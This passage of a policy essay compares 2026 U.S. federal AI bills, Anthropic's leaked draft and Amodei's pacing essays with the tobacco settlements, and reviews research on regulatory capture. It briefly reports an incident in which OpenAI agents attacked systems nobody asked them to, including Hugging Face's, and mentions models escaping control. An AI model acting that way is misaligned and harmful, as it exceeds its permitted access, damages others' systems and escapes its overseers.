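By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by presenting a rule about training as a rule about deployment. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace state laws on children's use of chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

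Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet written. The disclosure laws were meant as a first step, and he expected states to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. The draft would block those laws for three years. CAISI's authority would also end after three years, so Congress would have to renew it, and the companies could ask for more preemption in return. He feared that a framework adequate for 2026 might stay in place indefinitely.

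He would have accepted a narrower exchange, in which Congress replaced state laws on catastrophic-risk audits, disclosure and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that most AI safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill kept the audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards in place of separate state rules.

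The new bill's preemption seems to have moved towards Bullock's exchange. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says it would displace state laws that govern frontier AI, such as the three disclosure laws, but explicitly preserve laws on child safety and some other subjects. That would answer Bullock's objection about chatbots, but not his objection about future state laws on catastrophic risk, which the bill is designed to replace.

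The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What advocates would trade for a federal law

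Events over the summer made many advocates less willing to compromise. In the most serious, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but the incident gave the public a concrete example of developers losing control of their AI.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The letter, published by ARI (2026), made three main demands:

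1. The government, rather than the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent audits should be mandatory, and should cover models that companies use internally as well as those they release.
3. Federal law should set a strong minimum and leave states free to go further.

The signatories included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, along with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Citizen, which had fought the 1997 tobacco settlement, also signed. The signatories called these demands the minimum they would expect from a federal law.

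Bullock and the signatories both wanted binding federal rules and independent audits, and neither found the June draft's preemption acceptable. They differed over whether to allow any preemption of laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock would have allowed it if the federal replacement was strong and covered the same issues. The signatories asked Congress to let states add to federal rules, which even the narrower preemption he would accept would prevent.

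The letter did not rule out a deal, however. It warned against eliminating strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards", and some signatories might accept giving them up for stronger ones. Steinhauser had said in June that a national standard should be at least as protective as the state laws it preempts, which is close to Bullock's position. The letter also did not name the FRONTIER Act, so it is poor evidence of how each group would respond to a final version.

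### Anthropic's draft bill

In June Anthropic had published detailed principles for a federal law. Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should displace state laws only if it enacted a rigorous federal regime, and then only on the subjects that regime covered. It also argued that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei wrote at the time that regulators should treat AI models somewhat like aircraft and keep unsafe ones off the market.

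On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

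Even then, the Commerce Department could block the model only by petitioning a federal court and proving its own case, whatever an independent evaluator had found. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Developers would have to use independent evaluators, and could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They could certify their own qualifications, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

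The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. It would preserve child-safety laws, as the FRONTIER Act would, but unlike that bill it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it was under existing law.

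Bullock repeated his warning that unlicensed auditors would compete by offering low prices and lenient audits. Anthropic had itself warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework and suggested assigning evaluators to developers at random. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that the federal rules could not change as the technology did. With state laws displaced, only another act of Congress could strengthen the federal rules.

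Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research, but he thought its weaknesses mattered much more.

Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer reply. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it and answers it point by point.

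Cimino conceded more on preemption than on any other issue. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended some preemption by saying that certain members of Congress would not vote for a bill without it. That is probably true of the current Congress, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's opening proposal restricted states more than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that already had Republican support.

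Cimino replied that the figures in the thresholds for blocking a model came from California law. This is correct but incomplete, because California uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide what developers must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft used the figures to decide when the government could intervene, and also required the danger to be imminent. The Hugging Face incident caused little damage, and officials might have struggled to persuade a judge that the same agents were about to cause $1 billion in damage. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

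He defended the role of the courts more firmly. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He wanted judges to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He noted that workplace safety law already allows a judge to issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

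Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary decisions after Fable 5 came off the market in June. A requirement that officials justify an order in court would have helped it then. But the draft would also have protected every other developer, including any that Anthropic considered reckless. A temporary order followed by a prompt hearing would remove most of the risk of abuse, and Anthropic's June framework had listed that option.

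Accounts differ on whether the draft would have prevented another order like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it left export controls and other national security powers in place.

### Amodei's essays on slowing down

Amodei (2026) had by then gone further than his company's draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident showed what badly controlled agents could do. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, and noted that some forms of coordination would need the government's help to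 be legal.

Altman and Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might well suit a company in the lead. This possible self-interest is a good reason to have a public body set the pace, but it does not show that slowing down would be wrong.

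Amodei answered part of this on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
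2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
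5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public. Anthropic had meanwhile adopted its own 14-day waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps required some sacrifice from the company, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement, but Anthropic can abandon them at any time.

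The essay also moved away from the October draft's position on state laws. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He opposed any weakening of ordinary liability rules. The table compares the essay with Anthropic's two earlier proposals.

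| | June framework | October draft | 30 November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Possible licences and random assignment | Registered, but no licence or federal standards | Government agencies or licensed organisations |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Only by a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | By the government, through a defined process |
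| State laws on catastrophic risk | Displaced only by a rigorous federal law, on the subjects it covers | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; no power to suspend a model | Free to go further in most areas |
| Liability | No protection for complying with federal rules | State common law preserved, according to Cimino | No protection for complying with federal rules |

Mowshowitz, who had called the October draft unacceptable, strongly agreed with Amodei about states and liability. But the June framework had been stronger than the bill that followed it, so the new principles will mean more once they are written into a bill. The word "most" also allows some preemption.

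Other advocates thought the essay did not go far enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed it on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but doubted that rules within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thought that would require slowing development for many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reported that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

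Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and their Senate leader's office has said AI will be a top priority. They could pass a bill with less preemption than the FRONTIER Act, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Supporters would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

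## How far the tobacco comparison holds for AI

The AI bills of 2026 involve the same kind of bargain as the tobacco deals, though the terms and participants differ. In both cases, companies offered to accept federal rules in return for something from Congress, and their critics disagreed over how much to concede.

| | Cigarettes, 1997–2009 | Frontier AI, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies want | Liability protection in 1997; for Philip Morris later, a better reputation and predictable rules | Mainly one national set of rules; OpenAI also backed liability protection in Illinois |
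| What advocates want | FDA authority over the product | Binding federal standards and independent audits |
| Who negotiates for advocates | Matthew Myers and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | No single person or group |
| How rivals divide | Large companies united in 1997; Philip Morris against its main rivals by 2004 | Differently from one bill to the next |
| State laws | Product rules displaced; taxes, sales limits and smoking bans kept | Federal proposals would displace laws on frontier development but keep those on child safety |

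Cigarette makers in 1997 mostly wanted liability protection, while AI developers have mostly wanted federal preemption of state laws. A mistake about preemption may be easier to correct, because the June 2026 House draft would have displaced state laws for three years, whereas the 1997 settlement's limits on lawsuits could have lasted for decades. Some members of Congress want to expand liability for AI. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

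But preemption could do more damage in AI than in tobacco while it lasts. Under the 2009 Act, states could still ban the sale of menthol cigarettes while the FDA delayed. A sales ban would not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only inside the company. If Congress preempted state laws on how companies develop AI, states would have few other ways to deal with such a model.

No AI safety group appears to have the role that Myers had in 1997. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks, uncovered by Reuters, on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Three senators were leading the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. One of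 Reuters' sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks.

Anthropic partly fills the gap, a role no tobacco company played. Hashim notes that the company has long justified building advanced AI by arguing that a leading developer gets a voice in Washington, which it can use to press for policies against catastrophic risk. Philip Morris had to rely on health groups for credibility, and they objected when it tried to do so. Anthropic has its own credibility on safety, so a weak proposal from it could lower Congress's expectations more than one from Philip Morris could have.

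### Research on capture in AI policy

Researchers were comparing technology companies with tobacco companies before any of these bills existed. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked at how the two industries funded academic research and found that both gave universities more money when public opinion turned against them and legislation became more likely. They called the analogy imperfect but used it because it suggests what to look for and because readers already distrust tobacco money. The first reason is good, but the second assumes part of what the comparison ought to establish.

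*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the concern to the evidence that lawmakers use. According to the paper, an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom did not disclose their business affiliations in it.

Two other studies deal with lawmaking directly. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to no one who worked at a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

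Their definition of regulatory capture requires that a policy harm the public interest and that industry influence caused it. A bad law that companies had no part in is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good law. Philip Morris's help in passing the 2009 Act is therefore not enough to show capture. A critic would also have to show that the company's influence made the Act worse, as it probably did with the menthol exemption.

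The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People who apply it to AI usually mean that large companies want strict rules to keep competitors out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One thought developers had no reason to seek such barriers because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. The first reason is out of date, but the second is still good, because complying with rules costs little compared with training a model.

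Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but in 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. For example, a company might publish its own safety policy, and lawmakers might then use it as the starting point for a law. California's SB 53 fits this description, since Anthropic already published much of what the law requires. Wei and colleagues add that such influence is not always harmful. Their interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders suspected in early 2024, but the sample did not include the people best placed to explain the companies' motives.

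Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted signs of capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and drew up a list of 27 tactics, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws. Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and recorded 249 instances of those tactics.

Of the 100 articles, the team drew 25 at random from a collection its members had assembled because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, which the team selected from more than 24,000 search results. The first group averaged 3.2 instances per article and the Reuters group 2.3, so including articles from the team's own collection raised the total.

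At first, the two readers of each article recorded exactly the same tactics for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had no tactic in common. They settled their differences by discussion, which is a normal method. But with so little initial agreement, another team might have reached a very different number.

The study shows that the press has reported a wide range of tactics by AI companies, many of which tobacco companies also used. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, and that it creates red tape, which appeared in 15.

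Press reports cannot show how common each tactic is, because journalists can only report what they find out. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40 per cent of their own collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Yet according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. A similar study of news from 2003 would probably have missed the private talks between Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on laws. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also does not claim a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

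Unlike Wei and colleagues, they also count tactics without asking whether the resulting policy was bad. Under their definition of lobbying, a company that lobbied for a strong safety law would add to the total. The 27 tactics do not include supporting a law to burden rivals. The nearest is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful. The study therefore compares AI developers with the tobacco industry that fought regulation, and has little bearing on what Philip Morris did after 2000.

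### Benefits and competition

No level of smoking is safe, so supporters of the 2009 Act could argue that the size of the cigarette market mattered more than who led it. That argument doesn't work for AI, because AI has large benefits. A law that let a few developers raise their prices or kept useful products off the market would deprive the public of some of those benefits. Protecting an incumbent is therefore more harmful in AI than it was in tobacco.

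Governments require companies to test medicines even though medicines have large benefits, so AI's benefits do not weaken the case for safety rules. They also make regulation easier in one respect, because a regulator could hold AI models to a safety standard without threatening the whole industry. Applying drug law's safety test to cigarettes would have required banning them.

Governments also have less reason to exclude AI companies from policymaking than they had to exclude tobacco companies. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because regulators need technical knowledge. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists regulators' lack of this knowledge, rapid change, and the concentration of resources in a few companies among the reasons that AI regulation is especially prone to capture. Governments could reduce their dependence on developers by hiring more experts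 of their own, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

Market leadership is also much less secure in AI than it was in tobacco. Philip Morris led a shrinking market and would probably have stayed ahead without either deal. Stan's article names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, and any of them could fall behind. Ordinary paperwork is unlikely to prevent that, but a company that could lose its lead within months has a stronger motive to slow its rivals than Philip Morris had. This makes limits on the pace of development more suspect than audits or disclosure, because rivals catch up by building better models.

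*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the charge by arguing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It also acknowledges that large companies have often used existing rules to their advantage. A law could therefore help an incumbent even if the company never designed it as a barrier.

### Thresholds for small companies

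The strongest reply to the charge that AI laws keep out new companies is that most of these laws exempt small companies. The 2009 Act required premarket review for every new cigarette, whoever made it, but the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the June House draft apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose again that compliance costs $10 million a year. Developers above the threshold would pay less than 2 per cent of their revenue, and start-ups below it would pay nothing.

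This protection depends on what the threshold measures. The Senate negotiators wanted their bill to cover models with the most advanced capabilities, which could include one from a small company. That would make sense for safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue, but it would revive the concern about newcomers. Companies can also use thresholds to escape regulation. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the computing-power threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

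### Documents and warnings

Researchers can use Philip Morris's internal papers to check claims about why it wanted regulation, but no comparable archive exists for AI developers. The leaked October draft showed what Anthropic was asking for but not why. Hashim thinks the company wrote it to protect itself after the government had treated it arbitrarily. That is a guess, but a plausible one given the order that had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June.

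People can judge a bill fairly well without company documents, since a law binds a company whatever its motives. But without them it is harder to learn what a company knows about the dangers of its products, which was the most valuable thing the tobacco papers revealed. Those papers became public largely because people could sue, so liability protection for AI developers would make a similar archive less likely.

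AI developers have also warned the public about their products, whereas the heads of the cigarette companies swore in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The fraud charge that so damaged the tobacco industry does not apply to companies that say their product could cause a catastrophe.

A warning can still serve the company that gives it. Philip Morris admitted that smoking is addictive partly to improve its position in court. AI developers began giving warnings under much less legal pressure, which makes their warnings more credible. But warnings about AI's power can also attract investors and customers. And a company can be frank about risk in general while withholding details. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that OpenAI had published much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

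Critics can use a company's own warnings to challenge its policy proposals. Hashim pointed out that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently said that AI might become fully capable of improving itself in 2027. Yet the company's October draft would have left the Commerce Department unable to set standards for evaluators as the technology changed.

### Two readings of an endorsement

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who was only pretending. A company's endorsement of a law is a costly signal of concern for safety only if the law would cost the company more than the company stands to gain. The gains might include a better reputation, a heavier burden on rivals, or escape from a stricter law.

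Suppose a federal law would cost a developer $20 million a year but displace state laws that would cost it $30 million a year. (Both figures are invented.) Even a developer with no interest in safety would support that law, because it would save $10 million a year. If the federal law left the state laws in place, the developer would pay an extra $20 million a year, and its support would be much better evidence that it cared about safety.

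A proposed law should thus be compared with the laws a company would otherwise face, which change over time. Hashim wrote in October 2026 that stronger state AI laws were imminent. If he was right, a developer that supported a moderate federal law then was giving up less than one that supported the same law in 2023.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another thought large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have little new to do while competitors had to catch up. A third thought companies saw a chance to gain political advantage when rivals were behaving unpopularly. A public relations consultant had given Philip Morris similar advice in 2001. A company can have more than one of these motives, so evidence of self-interest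 does not rule out a sincere concern for safety.

A company may also want protection from the government rather than from competitors. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, wrote that Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. This accusation differs from the one against Philip Morris. The October draft would have made it harder to stop any developer's model, so it fits the experts' fear of weak rules better than Stigler's theory of barriers.

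### Evidence that would separate them

When a company supports rules that bind it more than its rivals, its support is hard to explain as self-protection. Philip Morris's support for the 2009 Act's flavour ban was weak evidence of sincerity, because the ban covered several of Reynolds's products but not Marlboro Menthol. For AI, the best examples concern the pace of development. A waiting period that begins when a model reaches a certain level of capability would delay the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. A limit on how fast the whole industry may advance would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, proposed both. If Anthropic is in the lead, its support for the waiting period is better evidence of sincerity than its support for the general limit.

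Another useful sign is whether a company still supports a bill after losing what it wanted. The cigarette companies abandoned the McCain bill once it offered them less than the deal they had signed. Philip Morris did better in 2009, when it kept supporting the FDA bill even though Congress had enlarged the required warnings.

AI developers have not yet faced a comparable choice in Congress. Anthropic has defended some preemption of state laws as necessary to win votes, but Democrats will control both chambers from January and may ask for less. Amodei has said that states should be free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic then supports a strong federal bill that leaves state laws in place, it will have shown that he was sincere.

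A company's private lobbying should match its public position. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Philip Morris did the opposite with two early FDA bills, criticising them in public while quietly gathering support for them. Anthropic's private draft bill was weaker than the framework it had published in June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the draft had gone to only a few congressional offices and left out some measures the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz answered that by sharing a draft bill, a company still tells Congress what it is asking for. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put a company with a reputation for promoting safety on the defensive. Outsiders can't count on leaks, but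 the stronger transparency rules that Wei and colleagues recommend might make it routine to compare companies' public and private positions.

Political spending is easier to observe. Birhane and colleagues note that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped set up a political committee that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". His donations are not the company's, but lawmakers can reasonably give a developer's request for regulation less weight if its leaders fund campaigns against strict rules.

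A company's conduct after a law passes may be the most revealing evidence, but it comes too late to help advocates decide whether to support the bill. Philip Morris joined a suit to block the picture warnings that the 2009 Act called for. In the 1997 settlement, the companies agreed not to challenge the advertising limits on constitutional grounds. An AI developer that supports federal audits could sign a similar promise before Congress votes. A developer that planned to fight the rules in court would have much more reason to refuse than one that already intended to comply.
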